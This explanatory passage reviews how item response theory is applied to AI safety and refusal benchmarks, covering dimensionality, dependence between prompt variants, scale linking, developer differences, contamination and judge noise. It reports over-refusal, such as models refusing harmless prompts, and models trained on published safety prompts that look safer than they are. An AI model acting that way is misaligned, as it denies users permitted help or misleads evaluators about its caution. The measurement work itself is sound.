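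*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers a still broader set of prompts. It fits a model with several traits to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Two main traits emerged, safety and general reasoning. Five jailbreak and harmful-content benchmarks other than HarmBench had correlations with the safety trait of 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value. HarmBench's direct and contextual prompts also aligned with that trait, but its copyright prompts did so much less. This agrees with Stewart and colleagues' result, which came from a partly different set of models.

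Some prompts in safety benchmarks mostly measured reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. The harmless prompts in the jailbreak benchmark WildJailbreak also measured reasoning more than safety, perhaps because a model has to work out that a suspicious request is innocent. Using both traits, BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. That baseline ignores differences in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show how much the second trait contributed.

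### Why the answers differ

| Study | Prompts | Models | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 315 harmful requests in ten languages | 16, most at four settings | One main trait |
| Stewart and colleagues | 398 from HarmBench | 81 | More than one trait |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 5,055 from eight safety benchmarks | 134 | At least two traits |
| Ai2 | More than 34,000 from 16 benchmarks | 100 | Safety and reasoning |

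The breadth of the prompts explains much of the difference between these results. MultiJail contains mostly short harmful requests, whereas the other collections add copyrighted text, harmless requests, factual questions or mathematics. The largest contrast in a collection tends to dominate the analysis. In Ai2's data, that contrast is between safety and reasoning, which could easily hide a modest difference between direct and contextual requests. Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different traits.

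The number of distinct models also matters. If the true correlation between two traits is 0.785, an estimate from 16 independent models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.92, compared with 0.68 to 0.86 for 80 models. With 16 models, Zhang and colleagues could hardly distinguish one trait from two moderately related ones. Their pool also includes Grok models that ran without step-by-step reasoning and were far less safe than the rest. A few such models fail on many prompts that the others refuse, which raises the correlations between all prompts and inflates the first eigenvalue. Repeating the analysis without them would help check for this effect.

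Related models can also make it look as if there are more traits than there are. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, which biases the apparent structure towards the dominant families. The HELM pool includes some models twice, for example with and without extended reasoning. When an analyst hides responses at random and predicts them from the rest, an extra trait can improve the predictions by capturing a quirk shared by two such entries. This is less of a concern for Stewart and colleagues' three-trait model, which fixes the groups of prompts in advance.

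The number of responses per prompt also affects the eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with exactly one trait and found that the first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. A low share can therefore come from noise rather than extra traits. They collected ten responses per prompt for MultiJail but only one for XSafety, so the drop in the ratio from 7.37 to 3.31 may be partly due to noise. It may also reflect XSafety's different contents, which include attempts to divert a model from its instructions.

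However, noise can't explain why several traits predicted held-out responses better, because random variation in one response doesn't help predict another. The HarmBench result is therefore better evidence for additional traits than a low eigenvalue ratio would be. Research on models' internal workings suggests a similar mixture. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes refusal as a shared commitment that takes different forms for different types of request.

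### Too little and too much refusal

The 2PL assumes that a higher θ always raises the chance of the right response. This assumption suits an ability such as arithmetic. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that it doesn't suit propensities, which are tendencies such as risk aversion that can cause failure when they are either too strong or too weak. Refusal looks like a propensity, since a model that refuses everything is useless.

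Their formula gives each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the chance of success is high between them:

P = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(b₂ − θ)))

The constant A sets the peak to 1, and the formula uses a steeper slope for narrow bands. Unfolding models, which are older psychometric models of attitudes, have a similar hill shape.

The lock template from earlier shows when this matters. If θ is strictness, a request to open my own bicycle lock has only an upper limit, because a model can be too strict but not too lax. A clearly harmful request has only a lower limit, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that the formula becomes the ordinary 2PL when the upper limit is removed. Calling refusal a propensity therefore doesn't undermine a difficulty scale for clearly harmful prompts, which requires only that more strictness makes the safe response more likely.

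The prompt about a neighbour's lock is a better candidate for a hill-shaped curve, where models in the middle of the scale respond well most often. A good response might ask whether the neighbour has agreed, or suggest calling a locksmith. Suppose the limits are −1 and 2 and the basic slope is 1.5. A model at θ = 0.5 responds well almost every time, a model at either limit does so about 53% of the time, and models at −2 and 3 do so only 8% of the time. Those last two fail for opposite reasons, but scoring responses as only one or zero hides the difference. Prompts like this therefore need at least three outcomes: too much help, too little, and about right.

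Harmless variants are hard to model even when their response curves have no peak. If 1 means a refusal for a harmful prompt and an answer for a harmless one, the chance of a 1 on a harmless prompt falls as strictness rises. The harmless prompt would then need a negative discrimination on the same scale as the harmful ones. Many fitting programs allow only positive values and would instead estimate a discrimination close to zero, as if the prompt didn't distinguish strict models from lenient ones. Total scores can also hide differences in strictness. In a test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score 50.

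If a refusal is always scored as 1, the curves all rise and a single scale of strictness becomes possible. But variants that have lost their harmful intent then fit that scale perfectly, as prompts that only the strictest models refuse, so no test of dimensionality would detect them.

Nobody appears to have fitted the band formula to refusal. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested it on four propensities, and the one closest to refusal is the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They pushed models towards either extreme with system prompts (instructions that apply to a whole conversation), and in most cases the estimated θ closely followed the prompts. Adding the propensities to a set of ability ratings raised the AUC for predicting performance on unfamiliar benchmarks by about 0.02.

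They had GPT-4.1 judge the limits of each band from the text, whereas a calibration would estimate them from responses. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, none of them refusal. Its generator wrote each item for a particular band, and a second language model then judged the band from the finished item. The second model recovered both limits exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%, on a seven-level scale. Judgements that coarse wouldn't distinguish two paraphrases of the same request.

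### Defining the class of prompts

A difficulty scale needs one trait to dominate within a defined class of prompts, not across all of safety. One such class is direct, single-message requests that are clearly harmful and scored by the same rule. Copyright prompts, harmless requests, and requests where partial help is best belong outside that class. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated each benchmark separately and argue that validating a safety score against other benchmarks makes little sense, because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

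A tester should define the class of prompts before looking at their difficulties and keep its composition the same across tests. In the seven-topic version of Stewart and colleagues' analysis, most topics other than copyright correlated at about 0.65 to 0.85. If fraud and weapons correlate at 0.75, a model's positions on the two differ with a standard deviation of 0.71. A tester who gives one model mostly fraud prompts and another mostly weapons prompts could mistake that difference for one in overall caution. Giving both models the same proportion of each topic removes most of the problem, even if every prompt is new.

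The tester can check each perturbation in the same way. For the 200 prompts described earlier, the tester can fit one trait for plain requests and another for hypothetical questions, then estimate the correlation between them. If the correlation is 0.95, the typical gap between a model's two trait values is 0.32, about the size of the standard error of a 20-prompt test, and a single scale would do little harm. If it is 0.8, the gap is twice as large, and hypothetical questions should have their own scale. With 80 independent models, the tester could tell these two cases apart, but with 16 the intervals would overlap.

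## Whether responses to variants of one request are independent

A test that contains only direct, clearly harmful requests may measure a single trait and still mislead if many of its prompts are variants of the same few seeds. Variants may violate local independence, because a model can react to a particular request in a way that its θ doesn't predict.

If a developer trained a model to refuse one published fraud request, the model will probably refuse paraphrases and translations of it too, even if it complies with other harmful requests. Similarly, a model that lacks the knowledge to fulfil a request gives no useful help however the request is worded, so if the scoring rule counts every harmless response as safe, the model passes every variant whatever its θ.

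We can add this reaction to the 2PL as an extra term γ (gamma):

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + γ − b)))

Each model has its own γ for each seed, which raises or lowers that model's chances on all variants of the seed together. The ordinary 2PL omits γ, so responses to variants of the same seed stay correlated after the fit has accounted for θ and b. Anything that makes a request equally hard for all models is part of the difficulty b and does not violate local independence.

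### Correlating the residuals

The usual check for dependence between two prompts is Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. It uses residuals, the differences between each response and its predicted probability. If a model has a predicted 73% chance of refusing a prompt, its residual is 0.27 when it refuses and −0.73 when it complies. Q3 is the correlation between the two prompts' residuals across all models. Researchers commonly treat a value above 0.2 as a sign of dependence.

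Q3 has a small negative bias because the tester estimates θ from the same responses. The best-fitting θ makes a model's residuals, weighted by discrimination, add up to zero, so if the residual on one prompt is positive, the others must be slightly negative on balance. With J prompts of equal discrimination, the average Q3 for independent responses is about −1/(J − 1), which is −0.05 for 20 prompts and −0.01 for 100. In 2017, Christensen, Makransky and Horton proposed subtracting the average Q3 of all pairs from each pair's Q3, so that the cutoff applies to the difference between a pair and the average.

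Chance is a bigger problem for safety tests because they are run on few models. The standard error of one Q3 value is roughly 1/√(N − 1) for N unrelated models.

| Models | Standard error of one Q3 | Independent pairs above 0.2 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.26 | 22% |
| 80 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 192 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | Almost none |

A test of 100 prompts has 4,950 pairs, and with 80 models about 190 of them would exceed the cutoff by chance even if all were independent. Rare failures make Q3 for a single pair even less reliable. If 4 of 80 equally cautious models fail each of two prompts, Q3 is −0.05 when no model fails both and 0.21 when one does.

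A simulated reference distribution accounts for both the bias and the rare failures. The tester uses the fitted curves to generate many artificial response tables with the same numbers of models and prompts but no dependence, then refits the curves to each table and records its Q3 values. The 95th percentile of those values is a cutoff suited to that test. This cutoff will be too low if many models in the real pool come from the same developer, because the simulation treats all models as unrelated.

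Hardy and colleagues use score tests instead. A score test measures how steeply the fit would improve if the analyst allowed one pair of items its own residual correlation. It doesn't require refitting the model, and it also estimates the correlation's size and sign. In the simulation studies they cite, these tests keep roughly the right false-alarm rate with at least 200 test-takers and no more than about 50 items. The largest safety calibration has 192 models as test-takers, slightly fewer than 200.

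### Averages that can hide siblings

Zhang and colleagues reported average Q3 residual correlations for MultiJail of 0.027 within harm categories and 0.004 between them. They concluded that there is little dependence because 0.027 is below the cutoff of 0.2, but that cutoff is meant for single pairs, and 0.027 is an average over a great many. Their reported effect size implies that the individual values had a standard deviation of about 0.11, so some pairs must have been well above 0.2, through either dependence or noise.

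An average over a category also gives very little information about dependence between translations of the same request. Suppose the 315 requests fell evenly into the 18 categories and each translation counted as a separate item. Each prompt would then share its category with about 174 others, only nine of them translations of the same request. If those nine had an average Q3 of 0.3 and the rest 0.012, the category average would still be 0.027. If Zhang and colleagues instead combined the ten languages into one item per request, the average includes no pairs of translations.

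The measurements on capability tests used far more models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated five benchmarks on 3,467 to 4,680 models each and computed the adjusted Q3 for pairs of items.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 0.8% | 0.1% |
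| HellaSwag | Common-sense completion | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| ARC | Science questions | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 2.1% | 0.6% |

With thousands of models, chance explains hardly any of these pairs. Li and colleagues suspect shared templates or overlapping topics, and they conclude that local independence holds reasonably well for each benchmark as a whole. Judging the benchmark as a whole is fair when its items are mostly unrelated, but it would be a poor test for generated variants. A set of 100 seeds in five forms each has 124,750 pairs of prompts, of which 1,000 (0.8%) come from the same seed. If every same-seed pair exceeded 0.20 and no other pair did, the set would still have a slightly smaller share of pairs above 0.20 than HellaSwag.

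Hardy and colleagues ran score tests on repeated small samples of items from capability benchmarks. Responses to some pairs of items stayed more alike than the fitted model could explain under all six structures they tried. Benchmark labels accounted for only part of the pattern, so similarity between items in the same benchmark is probably not the only cause. Hardy and colleagues point out that an unmodelled trait, such as how well a model follows formatting instructions, would produce the same score test result as two redundant questions.

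None of these studies appears to report the residual correlation between variants of the same request, which is the number a tester needs. The MultiJail responses are public, so anyone could compute this correlation for translations without running any models. Even with so few distinct models, the average over all pairs of translations of the same request would be informative.

*A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (Huang, Zhang and Chang, 2026) tested whether similarity in the text of items predicts dependence between their responses, using a questionnaire about close relationships that 35,278 people had answered. Across pairs of the questionnaire's 36 statements, the rank correlation between text similarity and residual correlation was −0.10 when similarity was measured by shared word sequences, 0.06 when it was based on word counts,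 and 0.50 when the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated it.

There is a simpler explanation for much of that result. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety and avoidance, but Huang and colleagues seem to have fitted only one. The residuals of statements that measure the omitted trait would then be correlated, and Claude may mainly have recognised which statements were about anxiety and which were about avoidance. Telling apart two rewordings of one request requires a much finer distinction.

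### Failures that overlap across wordings

Zhou and colleagues sent 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, to five models. If failures in the different forms were unrelated, between 26% and 58% of requests would fail in at least one form, depending on the model. The observed figures were 12% to 28%, which looks like direct evidence of dependence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the forms are positively correlated, and they attribute part of this to the translation software that three of the four new forms share.

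The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that local independence fails. The calculation behind the 26% to 58% treats all 370 requests as equally difficult. Suppose instead that 15% of requests are hard, with a 90% chance of failure in any form, and the other 85% are easy, with a 2.6% chance. Suppose also that the five outcomes for each request are independent. The average failure rate is then 15.7%, the same as DeepSeek-V3's average over the five forms. If all requests were equally difficult, 57% would be expected to fail at least once at that rate. In this example 25% do, and DeepSeek-V3's figure was 25.1%.

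Shared difficulty is therefore enough to produce the whole overlap for that model. It can also explain Zhou and colleagues' finding that testing three of the five forms finds, on average, 85% of the requests that fail in at least one of the five. In the example, testing three forms finds 84%.

Responses would show dependence if a model failed several forms of a request that equally cautious models refuse, and did so more often than expected by chance. Five models are far too few to compute Q3 for any pair of prompts. But Zhou and colleagues released the label for every response, so an analyst could pool all 370 requests to estimate how much γ varies. The estimate would apply only to those five models.

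### Sorting the pairs

The design described earlier, with 20 seeds in five forms and two variants per form, would measure dependence properly. Its 200 prompts make 19,900 pairs, which the tester can sort by what the prompts in each pair have in common.

| The two prompts share | Pairs | What a high average Q3 would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and form | 100 | Near-duplicates |
| Seed only | 800 | Models react in their own ways to particular requests |
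| Form only | 3,800 | Models react in their own ways to a form, such as translation |
| Neither | 15,200 | A poorly fitting curve or a missing trait |

The comparison between "seed only" and "neither" isolates γ. It needs few models because most of the noise in single pairs averages out. If the responses were independent, chance would typically move the average of the 800 pairs by about 0.004 with 80 unrelated models and 0.008 with 20. A tester with 20 models could therefore detect an average dependence of 0.05, even though 20 models are too few to judge any single pair.

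The "form only" row matters because the 2PL omits other reactions besides γ. A model with poor Thai may respond unexpectedly to all the Thai prompts, whatever the request. The MultiJail calibration handles this with a separate shift for each configuration in each language, and a tester could do the same for hypothetical questions.

### How many prompts a family is worth

The design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, measures how much information is lost when variants are dependent, as it did earlier for related models. Here n is the number of variants per seed and ρ is their residual correlation. If 100 prompts consist of five variants of each of 20 seeds, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 prompts provide as much information as about 45 independent ones.

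If all 100 prompts had a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty close to the model's θ, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.20. The actual standard error would be 0.30, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true θ only about 81% of the time. Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels out unknown differences in difficulty between clones, but it doesn't cancel out γ, because each model has its own.

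Writing more variants of the same seeds soon stops paying.

| Variants of each of 20 seeds | Prompts | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| 5 | 100 | 71 | 45 |
| 10 | 200 | 105 | 54 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 64 |

The effective number of independent prompts cannot exceed the number of seeds divided by ρ, the correlation between responses to variants of the same seed. With ρ = 0.3, even a million variants of 20 seeds would count as at most 67 independent prompts.

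Nobody has shown that ρ is as high as 0.3 for safety prompts. For prompts with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty near θ, ρ would reach 0.3 only if reactions to individual requests were strong, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 for γ, which is larger than the usual spread of θ. A standard deviation of 0.5 would give a ρ of only about 0.06, and the 100 prompts would then carry as much information as about 82 independent ones. Smaller reactions are enough when discrimination is higher, and at 2.7, the average in MultiJail, a standard deviation of about 0.56 gives a ρ of 0.3.

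Dependence can also distort the calibration. If one seed supplies a large share of the prompts, the fit shifts θ towards each model's reaction to that seed, and the seed's variants appear highly discriminating. An adaptive test, which favours highly discriminating prompts, would tend to select these variants together and stop far too early, with a misleadingly small standard error.

### Testlet and bifactor models

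A testlet is a group of items that share material, such as the questions about one reading passage. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang introduced testlet models in 1999 by adding a random effect for each combination of person and testlet to the ordinary 2PL formula. For safety prompts, the testlet is the item family and the random effect is γ, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the tester estimates. When σ is near zero, the model is nearly the same as the ordinary 2PL, and a larger σ increases the standard error of θ to account for the dependence within a family.

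Wang and colleagues used effects of this kind, one for each article and one for each day, to analyse the reading programme in which only one student sees each question. The 25 students had each read between 60 and 304 articles. Nearly all the estimated standard deviations of these effects were large, with intervals well away from zero, so they concluded that local independence didn't hold.

The evidence is stronger for the days than for the articles, because the statistical model treats the software's difficulty rating for each article as exact. If the software rates an article as easier than it is, a student will do unexpectedly badly on all its questions, and this shared difficulty will show up in the fit as an article effect. Shared difficulty can be mistaken for a different effect in Zhou and colleagues' data too. A safety tester can avoid the confusion by sending every variant to many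 models, so that b can be estimated separately from γ.

A bifactor model is more flexible because it gives each prompt two discriminations, one for the general trait and one for the trait specific to its family:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀θ + a₁γ − c)))

Here c sets the prompt's difficulty. The testlet model is the special case in which a₁ equals a₀ for every prompt. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the bifactor model with one specific trait per benchmark predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a single-trait model.

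Two of their other results are reasons not to read too much into such a fit. When they assigned items to benchmarks at random, the RMSEA of the bifactor model rose only from 0.049 to 0.058, so a flexible structure can fit fairly well even with meaningless groups. A tester can run the same check by shuffling variants among seeds and refitting. Scores on the specific traits were also unreliable for four of the six benchmarks (0.25 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect), even with thousands of models. With 80 models and five variants per seed, a testlet model with one σ for all seeds is about as much as the data can support. A tester would use it to get a realistic standard error for θ, but the individual γ values would be too noisy to report.

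### Using one variant, or scoring the family

The simplest remedy is to include only one variant of each seed in a test and switch to a different variant next time. This works best when seeds are plentiful, since 45 seeds used once each give about as much information as 20 seeds with five variants each at ρ = 0.3. With only 20 seeds, using one variant of each would reduce the test from the equivalent of about 45 independent prompts to 20, so it is better to keep all the variants and correct the standard error.

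Different seeds can also overlap if two people wrote nearly the same request. Huang and colleagues simulated an adaptive test that had to draw at least three and at most ten of its 20 items from each of four groups of similar items. This constraint raised the typical error in the trait estimate from 0.106 to 0.115, so spreading the items out reduces precision only slightly.

Another option is to score the family as one item by counting how many of a seed's five variants got a safe response. The tester then fits an item response model for graded scores from 0 to 5, and only responses to different seeds need to be independent. Every model has to receive the same five variants, and the score no longer shows which variants got unsafe responses. Counting a family as safe only if all five responses are safe is stricter, and measures how a model does on its worst variant instead.

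Scoring one response on several criteria creates a similar family. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the verdicts on different criteria are independent given the quality of the response. That is a weaker assumption than independence given the model's θ, because one unusually poor response can fail every criterion. A tester who wants to measure the model should therefore combine the criteria into one score per response.

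A tester who only needs a margin of error for a refusal rate doesn't need any of these models. Zhou and colleagues computed their intervals by randomly resampling whole requests, each with all five forms, 5,000 times. Resampling individual prompts would have split up the families and made the intervals too narrow. Keeping each family together accounts for dependence of any size and for differences in difficulty between seeds.

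## Whether the scale holds across developers, later models and judges

Even with correct margins of error, a prompt's difficulty estimated this year may not apply next year or to another developer's models. Testers keep adding models and prompts, so they need a way to put each new calibration on the old scale and to detect when the old scale no longer fits.

### Joining two calibrations

Each calibration sets its own zero and unit from the models in it. A linear link converts a difficulty b from a new calibration into its value b′ on the old scale:

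b′ = Ab + B

The same link converts a model's θ, while an item's discrimination a is divided by A. Both constants, A and B, come from anchor items, which appear in both calibrations. The simplest method sets A to the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, then chooses B so that the anchors' converted difficulties have the same mean as their old ones.

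| Anchor | Old calibration | New calibration | New calibration if the third anchor has become easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

If all three anchors are stable, their new difficulties have half the old spread, so A is 2 and B is 1.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. A model at θ = 1 in the new calibration is then at 3 on the old scale. The last column shows the case where developers have trained newer models on the third prompt, lowering its difficulty by 1.5 on the old scale. A is then 4 and B is 1.5, which puts the same model at 5.5.

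Using more anchors reduces the error, but its direction is still predictable. Suppose there are five anchors, the link only shifts the scale (A = 1), and newer models are 1 unit more cautious on average. If one anchor has become easier by 1.5 units, B comes out as 1.3 instead of 1. Every new model then looks 0.3 units safer than it is, and the four stable anchors seem to have become 0.3 units harder. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* describes this artefact in Winsteps, a program for fitting the Rasch model, where the apparent shifts always sum to zero.

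The link can't detect a shift that all the anchors share, because their old and new difficulties would still fall on a straight line.

Links can be imprecise even when the anchors are stable. In *IRT Equating using mirt*, Briggs simulated two tests with ten shared items and 500 test-takers each. The second group's true average was 0.5 on the first group's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Three standard linking methods gave estimates of 0.45 to 0.58 for the average and 0.51 to 0.71 for the standard deviation. Someone two standard deviations above the second group's average has a true position of 2.1, but the methods gave estimates of 1.5 to 2.0. Errors in the slope A matter most for the safest models. Safety calibrations have far fewer test-takers, so links between them would be even less precise.

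Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, repeats a long-standing recommendation to use at least 20 items or 20% of the test as anchors. The anchors should also resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) adds that expecting anchors to stay exactly stable is unrealistic and unnecessary. Small shifts in both directions mostly cancel, so the main danger is a shift that most anchors share.

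A tester can also hold the anchors' old parameters fixed and estimate only the new items. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, tested this on capability benchmarks with about 400 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted full scores within 2 to 3 percentage points. Anchors spread across the range of difficulty and discrimination worked much better than anchors chosen for the highest discrimination. On one of the two benchmark suites, the method became reliable only with about 100 reference models. The experiment shuffled existing datasets to imitate a growing suite, so it hardly tests whether anchors drift as developers release new models.

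Language models can also link scales, because the same model can answer any number of prompts. Li and colleagues split each large item bank into subsets, calibrated them separately and used a shared set of models to connect them. A safety tester could do this over time with open models whose weights it has stored. These models' positions on the old scale are known, so their responses to new prompts can be used to estimate the prompts' difficulties on that scale. Newer models then need to answer only the new prompts. With 20 stored models, each new prompt's difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.5, but averaging over 25 prompts would reduce the independent part of that error to about 0.1.

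Stored copies of old models stay fixed, so using them to link the scale to new models avoids the problem of anchor prompts that developers have trained on. This link still requires the fresh prompts to work the same way for old and new models, and it fails if the old models comply with nearly all of them.

### Comparing developers at the same θ

A tester can check for differential item functioning between developers with the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts models into bands of similar θ, compares the developers' pass rates on each prompt within each band, and combines the results. If one developer's models are more cautious overall, they fall into higher bands, so that difference alone doesn't count as differential item functioning.

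Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench prompts, using three bands. To set a cutoff, they simulated 5,000 response tables with no developer differences and chose the value that each table's largest statistic exceeded in only 5% of tables.

| How they matched the models | Prompts flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Prompts flagged by a second method |
|---|---|---|
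| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright prompts | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven harm topics | 2 | 5 |

The drop from 13 to 1 makes sense if the overall score mixes several traits, as the factor models of HarmBench suggest. Suppose one developer's models are better than another's at withholding song lyrics but worse at refusing direct requests. If we match the two developers' models on the overall score, the first developer's models will look unusual on both kinds of prompt. Matching on the separate scores removes the discrepancy.

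But the separate scores could hide real differences. If a developer had trained its models heavily on cybercrime prompts, their cybercrime scores would rise, and the tester would match them with models that are more cautious in general. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out real differences in particular domains. Models from the same developer also share training methods, which may have inflated the original 13.

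The test could detect only very large differences. With 21 models from one developer, 11 from the other, and a cutoff adjusted for testing 398 prompts, it would flag a prompt that about half the models pass only if the developers' pass rates differed by roughly 70 percentage points. It would almost always miss a change like the one in the opening example, where training on a published prompt raised refusals from 50% to 82%. The fact that it flagged only one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the other 397 work alike for both developers.

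Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used far more models to test whether such differences change rankings. They studied five capability benchmarks and five model families, including Llama and Qwen. They split the models in half by who had released them. They used one half to select the items that worked most similarly across families, keeping the original balance of topics and difficulty, and then scored the other half on only those items.

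The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed. But of the pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% reversed on four benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when Zheng and Yang chose equally short tests at random. On the fifth benchmark, the selected items caused no more reversals than random ones. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Near ties within the same family also reversed more often than expected by chance, so differences between families explain only part of the effect.

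Nobody appears to have repeated this on refusal. Near ties are probably even more common there, because many models score close to the maximum.

### Newer models near the ceiling

The three nearly saturated sets in HELM Safety are SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest. At their average pass rates of 92% to 94%, a prompt with a discrimination of 1 gives about a quarter of the information it would give at a pass rate of 50%.

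Older models can provide good estimates of these prompts' difficulties, but those estimates are of little use for predicting how newer models will behave. For example, if two prompts have a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 1 and 1.5, models at θ = 0.5 refuse them 62% and 68% of the time, a difference that a calibration on 80 models could easily miss. At θ = 4, the predicted failure rates are 1.8% and 0.25%, a sevenfold difference. A small error in the middle of the curve becomes a large relative error in the failure rate at the top, where testers most need to predict rare failures.

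Easy prompts also make poor anchors. If a model refuses all 20 anchors, its responses give only a lower limit for θ. Harder variants would help, but nearly all the stored older models may fail a variant that challenges the newest ones. The tester then needs models from the years between to link the old models to the new, and errors accumulate with each link. Four links with independent standard errors of 0.15 give a combined standard error of 0.3.

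### Training on published prompts

*Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls training on published test items rational behaviour for a developer whose market value depends on its leaderboard position. Developers can also train on these items by accident. Land and Bikel looked for signs of such training in reward models, which grade other models' responses during training. They checked how often reward models agreed with the official answer on benchmark items where that answer was wrong. One reward model from the Skywork series agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with either contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, which their data can't distinguish.

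Safety testers could use mislabelled prompts in the same way. If a model refuses the harmless dating-app question in a published set of "harmful" prompts but answers new questions like it, the model was probably trained on that set.

Exam boards have a milder version of the problem. *A review of the effects on IRT item parameter estimates* (2010) lists exposure, wording and position in the test among the causes of changing item parameters. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science education, treats its anchors as constant from one round to the next. *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models* (Park, Lee and Xing, 2016) analysed 21 of those anchors from 1999, 2003 and 2007 and found evidence of drift.

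*LLMEval-Fair* (2026) followed nearly 60 models over 30 months and reported contamination that fixed benchmarks can't detect. Fresh prompts can reduce contamination, but they can't replace the anchors, which keep the scale consistent only if their text stays the same. The anchors are therefore the prompts that developers have had the most chances to see. A fresh variant has no calibration of its own, so the tester has to estimate its difficulty from its family, which leaves its individual difficulty uncertain, or use stored models. *Is procedural generation really contamination resistant* adds that detailed scoring rules are difficult to keep aligned with newly generated tasks, and describes a benchmark that generates the task and its scoring rule together.

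The family's average difficulty may drift too, since training on a published seed can carry over to its variants. A tester can check for this by comparing a newer model's results on each published seed, on fresh variants of that seed, and on fresh families. If the model does unusually well only on the published wording, it has probably memorised that wording. If it does unusually well on the whole family but not on fresh families, it has learned to refuse that particular request.

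### Judges and endpoints

Most testers reach commercial models through an endpoint, an online address where a provider serves the model. The provider can change the software or the model itself without changing the name. To see how much responses vary without such a change, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same endpoints more than once. For the typical endpoint, the Do-Not-Answer classifier's verdicts differed between runs on 2.8% of items. The figure was 25% on TruthfulQA, whose judge compares each response with reference answers.

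This much disagreement distorts the response curve. If all of it came from random errors in the ones and zeros, 25% disagreement between two runs would mean that about 15% of the entries in each run were wrong. A model that is truthful 99% of the time would then score about 85%. With 2.8% disagreement, it would score nearly 98%. A linear link can't correct this, because the errors lower the top of the curve and raise the bottom.

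One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared this with the 2.0% disagreement expected from resampling and concluded that the endpoint's behaviour had changed under the same name. The choice of comparison matters because 33.6% is only moderately above the 25% disagreement typical for this judge. The researchers recommend measuring ordinary disagreement on the same items with the same scoring method. Stored responses can also help identify a model. Using new responses from 16 endpoints on 500 items each, the researchers correctly matched 13 of 14 distinct models to their earlier responses.

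A judge can also make developers' models appear to differ. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports low refusal rates for Anthropic models on SimpleSafetyTests because the models directed users to support services instead of plainly refusing, and the automatic judge counted this as engaging with the request. The responses didn't provide the harmful help. In a calibration, such prompts would look unusually hard for Anthropic's models. Scoring the same responses with a second judge would reveal the mistake.

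A prompt's difficulty depends on the threshold for "safe". Suppose a judge grades responses as harmful, careless or safe, and a prompt has a difficulty of −0.5 if careless responses pass and 0.7 if they fail. With a discrimination of 1, a model at θ = 1 passes 82% of the time under the lenient rule and 57% under the strict one. A stricter rule cannot make a prompt easier, because every response that passes it also passes the lenient rule.

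If the tester adopts the stricter rule between two calibrations and every prompt becomes 1.2 units harder, the anchors will make the newer models look 1.2 units less cautious than they are. Rescoring the old responses under the new rule prevents this and requires no new responses. The shift probably won't be uniform. Models may often give half-careful answers to medical questions but either refuse or fully answer a request for a scam email. The stricter rule would then raise the difficulty of the medical prompts much more than that of the scam prompts and change the order of difficulty.

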